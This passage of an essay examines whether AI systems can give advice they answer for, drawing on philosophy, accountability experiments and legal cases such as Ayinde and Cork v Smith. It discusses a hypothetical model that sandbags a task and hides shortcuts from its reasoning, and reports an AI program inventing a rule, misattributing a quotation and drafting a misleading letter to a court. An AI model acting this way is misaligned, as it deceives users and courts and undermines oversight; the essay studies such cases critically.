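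The foot example seems less clear than Véliz suggests. Suppose the zombie moves because the woman is in pain, would have stayed if she hadn't minded, and would have moved for a stranger too. It lacks sympathy, which would matter a great deal in a friend, but her pain still seems to be the reason it moved. Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with reasons, only program it. This fits older software better than language models, which often change a recommendation when a user gives them an argument. That doesn't show that they value anything, but it makes it harder to say they can only follow instructions.

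She also has the practical worry that blaming algorithms would let the people who make and use them escape blame. Air Canada's defence in *Moffatt*, at least as the tribunal understood it, shows that this could happen. But one party's responsibility doesn't have to cancel another's. A hospital can be responsible for employing a careless surgeon who is also to blame.

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) focuses on advice. Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night. Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought about the decision, but sees nothing wrong with Brian using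 an app to work out what a mortgage would cost, or with Charles following an engineer's advice about his car.

Sparrow explains the difference by saying that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father might help Adam by saying something that would be banal on a tea towel. Her life shows that she understands what is at stake, and she can stand behind her words. A machine has no such life. Here and in his later paper with Flenady, Sparrow also connects remorse with an expressive face and body, which machines lack.

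Adam seems shallow, but the app may not be the reason. He would be just as shallow if he had obeyed a wise aunt without thinking. Sparrow's emphasis on faces also seems too strong, since people take moral advice from writers who died long ago. Sparrow's point about having lived a life holds up better, because those writers had lived one.

Sparrow's argument is compatible with machines giving a lot of advice. Whether to have a knee replaced is mostly a question about what is good for the patient, so it is more like Brian's mortgage than Adam's dilemma. It would also be a moral question if, for example, the patient cared for a disabled wife who would be alone while he recovered.

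The worry about remorse is related to an older one about punishment. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should be responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity, and argued that nobody could punish the weapon unless it could suffer. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Véliz agrees with Sparrow. She says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom can punish only a being that values it.

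This is a strong objection to holding machines accountable, but a weaker one to calling them answerable. Even if nobody could punish a system, it might still be able to defend a recommendation, or withdraw it when a patient showed that the reasons for it were bad.

### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that current language models can't be responsible because of how they produce text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program then selects one, often at random according to those probabilities. If the knee patient asks the same question twice, the model may recommend surgery the first time and waiting the second. Keshet says that this randomness isn't choice, even if it can look like a change of mind, and that a responsible agent must regard what it does as its own and be able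 to endorse or reject it later.

Keshet also argues that a model's words mean nothing to the model. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models, even those that write out their reasoning before answering, because they generate the reasoning in the same way as the rest of their output.

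Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. But the model calculates the probabilities before the random selection, and an operator can turn off the randomness so that the program always picks the most probable token. That wouldn't make the model any more responsible, so its lack of responsibility can't be due to randomness. Its responsibility depends on whether calculating the probabilities could involve weighing reasons.

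Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that an AI system could answer for itself. A model that learned to predict text may have done so by developing an internal model of the world, and Sekatskaya says that critics confuse the training task with the mechanism that performs it. One study the paper cites found that advanced models handle multi-step problems in a shared internal workspace before they produce any text. If this is right, Keshet can't infer from the way a model outputs words that no reasoning led to them. Whether the reasoning means anything to the model is a harder question, and evidence of a workspace won't settle it for people who think that meaning requires consciousness or a body.

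Keshet equates the agency that current models lack with the free will that responsibility requires. This standard might also exclude companies. *Do group agents have free will?* (2025) notes that people treat companies as responsible even though philosophers have rarely discussed in depth whether companies have free will. Its main example of a defence of corporate free will relies on responsiveness to reasons, which an AI system might also have.

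### Do current systems respond to reasons?

Current systems respond to moral considerations in at least a weak sense. If the knee patient told a good chatbot that he only wanted the operation because his daughter was pressuring him, the chatbot would probably take this into account. Sekatskaya counts current reasoning models as weakly responsive to reasons. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) are more sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. But they allow that a future system could have a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness.

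Suppose a model that helps with research has ethical doubts about a task and does it badly without saying so, and another model takes shortcuts and leaves them out of its written reasoning. Both lack candour, and a person who relied on either one's account of its work could be badly misled.

Drawing conclusions about agency from such cases is much harder. People also hide shortcuts and do half-hearted work on projects they disapprove of, and they are still moral agents. But a lack of candour doesn't show that a model is an agent either. If developers had penalised the second model for writing about shortcuts, it might have learned to write about them less often without intending to hide anything.

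The model with ethical doubts is a more suggestive case. If its doubts caused the bad work, moral considerations affected what it did as well as what it wrote. But it didn't disclose them, so it would have responded to a moral reason and failed to answer for doing so.

Human advisors don't always know what influenced their advice either. A surgeon may sincerely say she is recommending an operation because of the X-ray, when a bad experience with a similar patient influenced her more. She can still answer for the recommendation by giving reasons she is prepared to defend. Likewise, a chatbot might not need perfect insight into its own workings to answer for its recommendation. But refuting the reasons it gives should change the recommendation, and researchers can test whether this happens.

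Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, sets a less demanding standard. Brophy assumes that language models aren't moral agents and notes that they often construct their explanations after the decision. On this view, the decision to use them should depend on whether they reliably behave well and can give a justification that people find acceptable. Such a justification might help the knee patient's surgeon check whether the operation is defensible. It doesn't tell her much about what the system will recommend for the next patient, because the reasons it gave may have had little to do with its recommendation.

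### Keeping commitments and having something to lose

Suppose the patient goes back to the chatbot three months after the operation to ask why it recommended surgery. The company may have replaced the model, or the model may have no record of the earlier conversation. If the company gave it a transcript, it would be in much the same position as a colleague reading the notes of a surgeon who has moved abroad. Sekatskaya thinks that only more advanced systems will have lasting continuity. Keshet adds that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Developers might fix some of this with better memory, but a record would help only if the system treated its earlier statements as something to defend or correct.

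It is also hard to say what a current system could lose. It has no legal personality, so it can't own money. It also isn't clear that it meets Butlin and Viebahn's condition that losing credibility must penalise the speaker, because if the patient stops using the chatbot, the company loses the customer. Lawmakers could give an AI system its own fund for compensating people. This would help patients, but so would compulsory insurance, and an insurance fund isn't to blame for bad advice. A payment would be a sanction on the system only if losing the money mattered to it. This might not require feelings, since a future system with long-term projects that depended on people's trust would be worse off, in some sense, if they stopped trusting it.

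Blame can change what a current chatbot recommends, at least within a conversation. If the patient complains that it ignored his diabetes, it may apologise and revise its advice. But a chatbot that withdraws good advice as readily as bad is only responding to his displeasure. Fleig-Goldstein also observes that models often respond to a complaint about a serious error with something like "That's an excellent observation", and suspects that making them better at adapting may not be enough to fix this. A surgeon who accepts a complaint can do better with her next patient, but a chatbot usually can't apply the lesson in its next conversation unless the company saves it or trains the model on it.

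Current systems can do some of what answering for advice requires, mainly giving relevant reasons and revising a recommendation. They are much further from being accountable for that advice. Better memory and more honest explanations would bring them closer to answerability, but wouldn't make them accountable, because they would still have nothing to lose.

### Is retraining a punishment?

After a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company may retrain it or withdraw it. Similarly, a hospital may send a careless surgeon for more training or suspend her. The hospital may want both to protect patients and to condemn what she did. The condemnation makes the suspension a sanction. She loses income and standing, and she can understand the suspension's purpose and argue that it is unfair.

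Retraining a current AI system is better described as repair than as punishment. It adjusts the numbers inside the model, and it can work even if the model has no information about what went wrong. Engineers may call a low training score a penalty, but it involves no condemnation. Companies also withdraw models that have done nothing wrong, simply because newer ones are better or cheaper. Fleig-Goldstein's account fits this practice, since it treats even severe measures against a system that can't improve as ways of excluding it for incompetence, not as something it deserves.

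Retraining could be a sanction for a future system that understood what it had done, could dispute the charge and had something at stake. It might still be a strange sanction, because if retraining replaced all the values that led to the bad recommendation, it might be more like replacing a surgeon than teaching one a lesson. Persuading the system that its reasons were bad, and letting it change its own recommendations, would be closer to how people blame each other.

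However, withdrawing a chatbot can penalise the company behind it. If a regulator orders the chatbot offline, the company loses revenue and perhaps its reputation, and its managers can understand why. The same order can protect patients from a faulty system and punish the people who carelessly released it.

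## Whether accountability improves advice, and what AI advice does to blame

A chatbot company that could lose its product has a reason to be careful, and people expect the threat of a complaint to make a surgeon careful too. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people judge better when they have to answer for their judgements. Sometimes they do, but it depends heavily on whom they answer to and when they learn that they will have to. A smaller, newer set of experiments tests whether people who act on an AI system's advice get less of the blame.

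### Whom the advisor answers to

Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviewed research on how accountability affects judgements and choices. In this research, accountability usually means expecting to have to justify one's views to somebody else, which is closer to answerability than to blame. The literature has grown since then, and Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 experiments published up to 2016.

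Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most kinds of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and don't feel pressure to justify something they have already said or done. Because they don't know what the audience thinks, they can't simply agree with it and have to work out what objections might come up.

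Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which accountability improved people's judgement and others in which it made it worse. In some, accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their own hypothesis and gave better-calibrated probabilities, so that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. In others, they became defensive, avoided risks, or put more money into a failing project because they had already spent so much on it.

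Suppose the knee patient's surgeon has to present her recommendation to her colleagues before she gives it to him. If she doesn't know what they think about operating on people with diabetes, she will probably look for weaknesses in her own case. If she knows that the head of department always favours surgery, she can recommend surgery and expect no trouble. If the meeting instead takes place after the patient's infection, she has a reason to defend what she did. Patients nearly always complain at that last stage. Their complaints may still help if the surgeon expects them beforehand, but the research gives no grounds for thinking that she will reason well once she is answering one.

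An advisor also often knows what the person she advises hopes to hear. Being accountable to him could then make her advice more agreeable without making it better, as training a chatbot to please its users can. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found that in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, being accountable sometimes led advertising agency staff to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

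### Process and outcome

The effect of accountability also depends on whether the advisor must justify how she reached a recommendation (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. People who expect to explain their procedure search for information more thoroughly and are less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action. One suggested reason is that they feel safe as long as their procedure is defensible, whereas people who answer for results become too anxious to think flexibly.

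There are exceptions. In one experiment that Patil and colleagues discuss, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a formula the experimenters had given them, and tried to beat it. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. In medicine, trying to beat a formula could equally be a drawback, given how well simple formulas did in Meehl's review.

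The laboratory results may also overstate the benefits of process accountability. Participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think about what would be defensible to anyone. A surgeon, by contrast, knows what her hospital's guidelines recommend and can satisfy a reviewer by following them, even where they are bad for her patient. Experimenters also often promised the process groups an interview about their thinking but offered the outcome groups only money. The interview may have made people feel respected, which could explain some of the benefit.

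Judging advisors by results can encourage them to improve those results in harmful ways. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of the food company Heinz, which paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them, which cost the company money. A surgeon judged only by her infection rate could improve it by advising every diabetic patient against surgery.

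### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Many professions require advisors to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure is a weaker requirement than accountability, because an advisor can admit that she has something to gain without having to defend her advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects the people who receive the advice. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

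The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others, the advisors, examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisors also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two groups, advisors earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to a limit. In one of these two groups, the estimators were told about this incentive in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

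| Average per jar | Shared interests | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisors' suggestions by $4. Estimators who read the disclosure guessed about $2.50 further from the suggestions, so they may have trusted them less, but this difference was not statistically significant and was too small to offset the exaggeration. Their guesses were more scattered and had larger errors than without disclosure, even though the average guess was almost exactly right. They also earned less, but the drop was just short of statistical significance.

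Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisors may inflate their advice because they expect the estimator to discount it. Or they may feel that misleading people is fair once they have been warned, which Cain and colleagues call moral licensing.

In the coin-jar experiment, as Cain acknowledges, everyone tended to guess too low, so an inflated suggestion could accidentally bring an estimator closer to the truth. A second experiment therefore used four houses near the university that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. The 261 participants kept the same partner throughout, and advisors copied out the disclosure by hand. Advisors who shared the estimator's interests suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 if they didn't disclose it and $255,394 if they did.

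The three researchers also reported work on house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah repeated its main study in 2019. Advisors again exaggerated more when they disclosed. In both studies, there was little or no sign that disclosure changed advisees' accuracy or how much they discounted the advice, although advisees earned less with disclosure when Sah combined the two studies. So the evidence that disclosure can make advice worse is stronger than the evidence that it harms advisees.

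Cain describes another experiment, run with Moore, that suggests why a plain warning helps so little. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. One group read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up, a second that it came from a person trying to push them down, and a third that it was random. A fourth group read a vague warning like the ones companies use. The suggestions pulled the students' answers towards them, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference. A chatbot's general disclaimer is probably no more effective.

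Other experiments are more encouraging. *Nothing to Declare*, which reports three experiments with real money, found that disclosure can help when advisors are able to avoid the conflict of interest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave coin-jar advisors reputations to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients. Responding to the more positive findings in general, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the advisor's deliberate lying is unrealistically obvious, whereas doctors are often biased without meaning to be.

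A surgeon's disclosure could also put pressure on her patient. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes how people can trust an advisor less after a disclosure yet be more inclined to follow the advice. If the surgeon says she earns a fee for each implant, the patient may worry that refusing the operation would look like an accusation. He would presumably worry less about offending a chatbot.

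None of these results shows that accountability fails. The advisors in the coin-jar experiment were anonymous, and no estimator could ask an advisor how they had arrived at $24.

### Punishing people who took advice

The knee patient's surgeon might say that she recommended the operation because the hospital's AI system did. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used a choice about money to test whether this kind of excuse works.

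Sixty people chose whether to keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offsetting scheme. Some first read a text urging them towards one of the options, written either by a person or by OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest got no advice. Then 633 people, a representative sample of Americans, judged every combination of advice and choice. For each, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and every point they spent took three from the person who had chosen. They also divided responsibility on a scale from 0, where the person who chose was fully responsible, to 100, where the advisor was.

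The judges spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing people who chose selfishly without any advice. Advice changed this, but it hardly mattered who had written it:

| | Person's advice | AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Points spent on punishing a selfish choice, after selfish advice | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Points spent on punishing a selfish choice, after generous advice | 6.21 | 6.03 |
| Responsibility score when the person followed selfish advice | 37.79 | 35.74 |
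| Responsibility score when the person followed generous advice | 37.50 | 34.95 |

Selfish advice therefore partly excused people, and advice from an AI system excused them about as much as advice from a person. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference in punishment. The judges put slightly more responsibility on human advisors than on AI ones, but the gaps were only two or three points out of 100, and Leib and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory. With either kind of advisor, the judges put most of the responsibility on the person who chose.

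Leib and colleagues consider why the judges assigned responsibility slightly differently but punished equally. The difference may have been too small for anyone to spend money on, or the scale may have made people treat responsibility as a fixed amount to share out. The scale also did not include OpenAI or the researchers who had asked GPT-4 to recommend selfishness, so a judge who blamed either of them could only move the score towards the AI.

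The judges knew which option the advice had favoured but never read the advice itself, so we can't tell from the study whether an especially persuasive chatbot would be a better excuse. The study also didn't test expert advice, and a patient who follows a surgeon's recommendation has a much better excuse than a man who keeps £4 because a stranger told him to.

### One permitted action

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when an AI system narrows their options. The 274 participants supervised a delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone got into trouble, such as in bad weather, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants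 then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with a single permitted action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-option group also made the best decisions over the first nine rounds, and cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve decisions. This is awkward for anyone who wants a human supervisor to provide both safety and responsibility, because the group with the best results had almost nothing to decide and felt the least responsible.

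Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also see how someone could abuse this. For example, a hospital could give a surgeon a second button she would never have good reason to press, so that she felt responsible for recommendations she had no real power to change.

Participants also rated the AI system and its developer. The paper's abstract says these ratings did not differ between groups, but its results section reports that ratings of the AI differed significantly between people with one option and people with six. Faas and colleagues also conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, which they note conflicts with most theories of moral agency. That conclusion seems premature, because participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the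 crash of the drone", and someone could agree with it meaning only that the system caused the crash, as ice can be responsible for a fall.

### Perceived and deserved blame

These studies measure whom people blame or how responsible people feel, which doesn't settle who deserves blame. Leib and colleagues similarly distinguish descriptive research on how AI affects people's ethical decisions from normative work on how it should affect them.

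The last round of the drone study shows that feeling responsible can differ from being responsible. Every action led to a crash, but the people with six options didn't know this, and they felt more responsible than people who could see they had no choice. Their feelings followed the control they seemed to have. If a hospital's software made a surgeon feel like a bystander, she might still owe her patient an explanation, because she could have refused to use the software or told him what it was doing.

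Perceptions still influence whether a patient complains and what a jury decides. Mock-juror studies of doctors who use AI examine jury decisions more directly. A surgeon who feels less responsible may also check less carefully, though the drone study doesn't test this.

They can also bear on the philosophy in a limited way. Hinchman's example of the woman who tells a man the time depends on readers agreeing that she would feel slighted, so it would be much less persuasive if most people turned out not to react that way. But a reaction can be common and still be mistaken, as philosophers who reject moral luck would say of blaming a surgeon more because her patient got an infection.

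### What would count for or against each view

Some people say that advice, by definition, needs a speaker who can answer for it, and no experiment could refute a definition. But the view also suggests that people get better advice when they can question the advisor. Researchers could test this by repeating the coin-jar experiment and letting half the estimators ask their advisors to justify their figures. The view would gain some support if those advisors exaggerated less, and lose some if they exaggerated just as much and made up better excuses. Existing research only partly supports the prediction, because a patient whose hopes are obvious is not the kind of audience that makes people think harder.

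Someone who thinks reliability is enough could accept either result. If questioning advisors makes them more accurate, it is one more way of getting reliable advice, like the consultant's fear of being sued in the lease example. Evidence against this view would have to come from comparing equally accurate advisors. Suppose two groups of patients had advisors who were wrong equally often, but only one group could question theirs. If that group made choices that suited them better, or coped better when things went wrong, reliability would not be enough. If the groups fared the same, it would be hard to say what the patients who couldn't ask questions had missed.

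Testing the view that the people behind a system can answer for it requires evidence about organisations. It would support the view if companies tested their systems more thoroughly when their managers had to explain individual recommendations to patients, and if those explanations were useful to the patients. It would count against the view if managers mostly learned to follow a checklist. The drone study already counts against one version of the view, in which a hospital names a person as responsible for a system but gives her only one button to press. The punishment experiment provides very little evidence about the view because the judges had no way to blame a company.

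Public blame is poor evidence that an AI system could answer for itself. GPT-4's average score of about 35 out of 100 doesn't establish whether it was partly responsible for a selfish choice, and neither would a score of zero. Adapting the accountability experiments to AI systems would be more informative. Researchers could tell a medical chatbot that it will have to justify its recommendation to doctors whose views it doesn't know, and check whether it looks harder for objections. They could then give it good and bad objections, and a system that gave in to both would fail. A system that passed would probably impress Fleig-Goldstein more than Véliz, who could object that it still doesn't care whether the patient can walk.

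## Law: duties owed to clients and courts

Suppose the knee patient wants to sue the hospital over his infection. A chatbot tells him, correctly, that in England he usually has three years to bring a claim. A solicitor would tell him the same, but if she took him on as a client, she would also owe him duties that he, her regulator and the courts could enforce. Someone who thinks reliability is enough would say these duties are useful only because they make correct answers more likely. But if he needs the duties themselves as well as a correct answer, a chatbot could get the law right and still give him less than legal advice.

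### What a lawyer owes

The details vary between countries, but lawyers in England and the United States owe broadly similar duties:

| Duty | What the lawyer must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Know the relevant law, or find it and check it | The client can sue for negligence, and the regulator can discipline the lawyer |
| Loyalty | Put the client's interests before her own and avoid conflicts of interest | The client can sue for breach of fiduciary duty, and the regulator can discipline the lawyer |
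| Confidentiality | Keep the client's information private | The client can sue, the regulator can discipline the lawyer, and courts refuse to make either of them reveal privileged conversations |
| Candour to the court | Never mislead the court, and point out relevant law | The court can criticise the lawyer publicly, make her pay costs, refer her to her regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings |

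The duty of candour to the court differs from the other duties because the client can't release the lawyer from it. If the solicitor knows of a past court decision that could defeat the patient's claim, she has to tell the judge about it, even if the patient would rather she didn't. Theories of advice mostly concern what an advisor owes the person she advises, but a lawyer also has duties to people who never asked for her advice.

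The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is the baseline on AI for American lawyers. It applies existing duties to generative AI. According to Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools*, these include competence, confidentiality, candour, communication with clients, supervision of other people's work and the setting of fees. JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that the opinion doesn't bind state regulators or courts. Some states have issued their own guidance. Florida's, for example, recommends that lawyers get a client's informed consent before disclosing confidential information to an outside AI program.

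### *Ayinde* and the mislabelled tin

English judges went further in June 2025, when Dame Victoria Sharp gave the court's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) on two unrelated cases of lawyers citing decisions that did not exist.

In one of them, a trainee barrister drafted a man's claim for temporary housing from Haringey council. She cited five invented cases and wrote that the council had to house him while it reviewed his application, when the statute only permits it to. When the council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, the barrister drafted a reply that called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. The law centre that had hired her sent the reply almost unchanged.

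The man had housing by the time a judge heard the council's complaint. The judge still ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have drawn on AI-generated search summaries without realising what they were. She argued that her legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. Her side compared the citations to the wrong label on a tin that contained the right product, but Sharp said this missed the point entirely.

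The tin argument is a good test of whether correct answers are enough. It was weak on the facts, because the barrister had also got the statute wrong. But even if every principle had been right, a judge would have needed to look up the cases to check the principles, and couldn't have done so because the cases didn't exist. Someone who cares only about reliability could accept this much, since courts that can't trust citations will make more mistakes. They would find it harder to explain why the barrister was wrong to refuse to answer the council's questions, because the council was entitled to an explanation even if her client deserved to win.

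In the other case, a businessman was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank and a related company. He did his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor put it before the court without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Sharp found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. By putting his name to the material, the solicitor had vouched for it in Sparrow and Flenady's sense, but his assurance was worthless because he hadn't checked the citations.

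Sharp said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the government's database of legislation, before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research must check it too, just as they would check a trainee's work. Sharp doubted that users could reduce the danger much by asking the tool not to answer when it was unsure, as a tax tribunal had suggested.

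Under the newer requirement, heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take practical steps to make sure that everyone they are responsible for understands and complies with these duties. In future cases, courts will ask whether they have done so.

Contempt of court can lead to two years in prison. A lawyer who submits false material is in contempt only if they knew it was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Sharp thought the barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and then untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt. But the court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the barrister was so junior and partly because the proceedings couldn't have dealt with possible failings by the people who trained and supervised her. It referred her, the law centre's solicitor and the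 businessman's solicitor to their regulators.

These warnings did not end the problem. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026) concerns a dispute over the return of goods, in which solicitors filed three documents with incorrect citations. The judge suspected that the solicitors had used AI.

### Two misleading letters in *Cork v Smith*

In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), lawyers at Pinsent Masons, a large firm, made a routine application to the High Court. An insolvency practitioner was changing jobs, and they asked the court to transfer his cases to someone else. Their draft order would also have released him from liability for his work as a liquidator. Judge Mullen asked what gave him the power to order that release.

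A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program the firm was trying out. The program produced what looked like the text of Rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, which would have given the court the power it needed. The real Rule 12.37(5) is about who can apply for a transfer when one of the people being replaced is an administrator.

The program's answers also included repeated warnings to check the wording on the government's legislation website, which the solicitor apparently never did. A partner and a senior associate approved a letter to the court without checking the rule either. The solicitor then asked the program where the quotation came from. Its output wrongly identified the solicitor as the source. The solicitor removed the quotation marks, left the rest of the passage unchanged, and sent the letter.

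Mullen looked up the rule and asked the firm to explain. This time the solicitor pasted the real text into the program, which answered that the quoted words did not exist and that the honest response was to admit this and withdraw the claim. But the solicitor asked it to explain why the firm had referred to the rule, and it did. The senior associate, who didn't know that AI was involved, thought the passage summarised the solicitor's own research and wanted the letter to say so. So the firm told the court that it had never intended the words as a quotation.

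Mullen could not accept this and ordered the firm to explain what had really happened. It handed over 59 pages of the solicitor's exchanges with the program. Mullen concluded that both letters had misled the court, though the two senior lawyers hadn't meant them to. In his judgment, he publicly criticised both lawyers and the firm, which had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and agreed to pay the extra costs its clients had incurred.

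He also considered contempt proceedings against the junior solicitor, whom he did not name. The exchanges suggested a serious lack of care more than dishonesty, and he thought proceedings would be disproportionate. He left it to the regulator to find out whether the solicitor had honestly believed what the letters said. If the firm had admitted the mistake and apologised when he first asked, he might have done no more than make sure its clients didn't bear the cost.

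The program's advice about honesty was better than the solicitor's conduct, but the program wrote the misleading explanation as soon as the solicitor asked for it. A colleague who had said "we have to admit this" could have refused to draft anything else, or gone to the partner. The program's false account of where the quotation came from is also slight evidence that current systems cannot answer for themselves.

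The case also reflects poorly on human supervision. Three qualified solicitors had the chance to look up one rule, but only the judge did. But the written record let Mullen reconstruct what had happened much better than he could have from the lawyers' memories, so using AI sometimes makes it easier for people to answer for their work.

Invented quotations may be a temporary problem. Sharp was writing about freely available chatbots in 2025, and software that checked every citation against an official database would have caught most of the errors in these cases. But it would not have stopped the firm from sending its second letter, which quoted real rules and gave a false account of how the lawyers had used them.

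### What *Heppner* turned on

Confidentiality matters most to people who could be harmed by what they disclose. In 2025 American prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that they were investigating him, but before his arrest, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work through his possible defences. His lawyers hadn't asked him to, though he later shared the results with them. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

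In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. Attorney-client privilege protects a communication only if it is between a client and his lawyer, confidential, and made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff held that the documents failed at least two of these tests and perhaps all three.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff said that this alone defeated the claim. The exchanges weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train Claude on it and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found the question of Heppner's purpose harder to decide. Heppner said he had used Claude so that he could talk to his lawyers. But they hadn't told him to use it, so the question was whether he was seeking legal advice from Claude itself. When the prosecutors asked Claude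 whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it wasn't a lawyer and couldn't give formal advice.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a court case. Rakoff held that it didn't apply, because the lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

One passage in the ruling comes close to the view that advice needs a speaker who can answer for it. Some commentators had compared Claude to a word processor and concluded that it didn't matter that Claude wasn't a lawyer. Rakoff replied that privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", in this case with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline. But he had already decided the point on the simpler ground that Claude isn't a lawyer, and the claim would have failed on the same ground if Heppner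 had confided in a wise and loyal friend who wasn't one. So the ruling decides that the government could read what Claude told Heppner, but not whether Claude advised him in the ordinary sense.

Rakoff suggested that Heppner's exchanges with Claude might have been privileged if his lawyers had told him to use it, because Claude might then have counted as something like their agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions that the ruling left open, such as whether a lawyer's own use of AI is protected and whether a private AI system would make a difference. It also contrasts *Heppner* with a ruling by a federal court in Michigan on the use of ChatGPT by someone who had no lawyer. Such a person does all the preparation that a lawyer would otherwise do, so there is a better case for protecting that work.

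Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask what would happen to a defendant who used an AI translator. The question is a fair one about the parts of the ruling that concern confidentiality, because a defendant who can talk to his lawyer only through a translation program has much less choice than Heppner had.

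Confidentiality may be the easiest of a lawyer's duties to transfer to a company. A statute could forbid chatbot companies to disclose legal conversations and stop courts from ordering them to. Until that happens, a user's question to a chatbot may be used as evidence against him, even if the answer he gets is excellent.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Laws against the unauthorised practice of law forbid people without a licence from doing legal work for others. In March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI under one of these laws in a federal court in Illinois. The following allegations come from the insurer's complaint (Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, 2026), and the court has not yet tested them.

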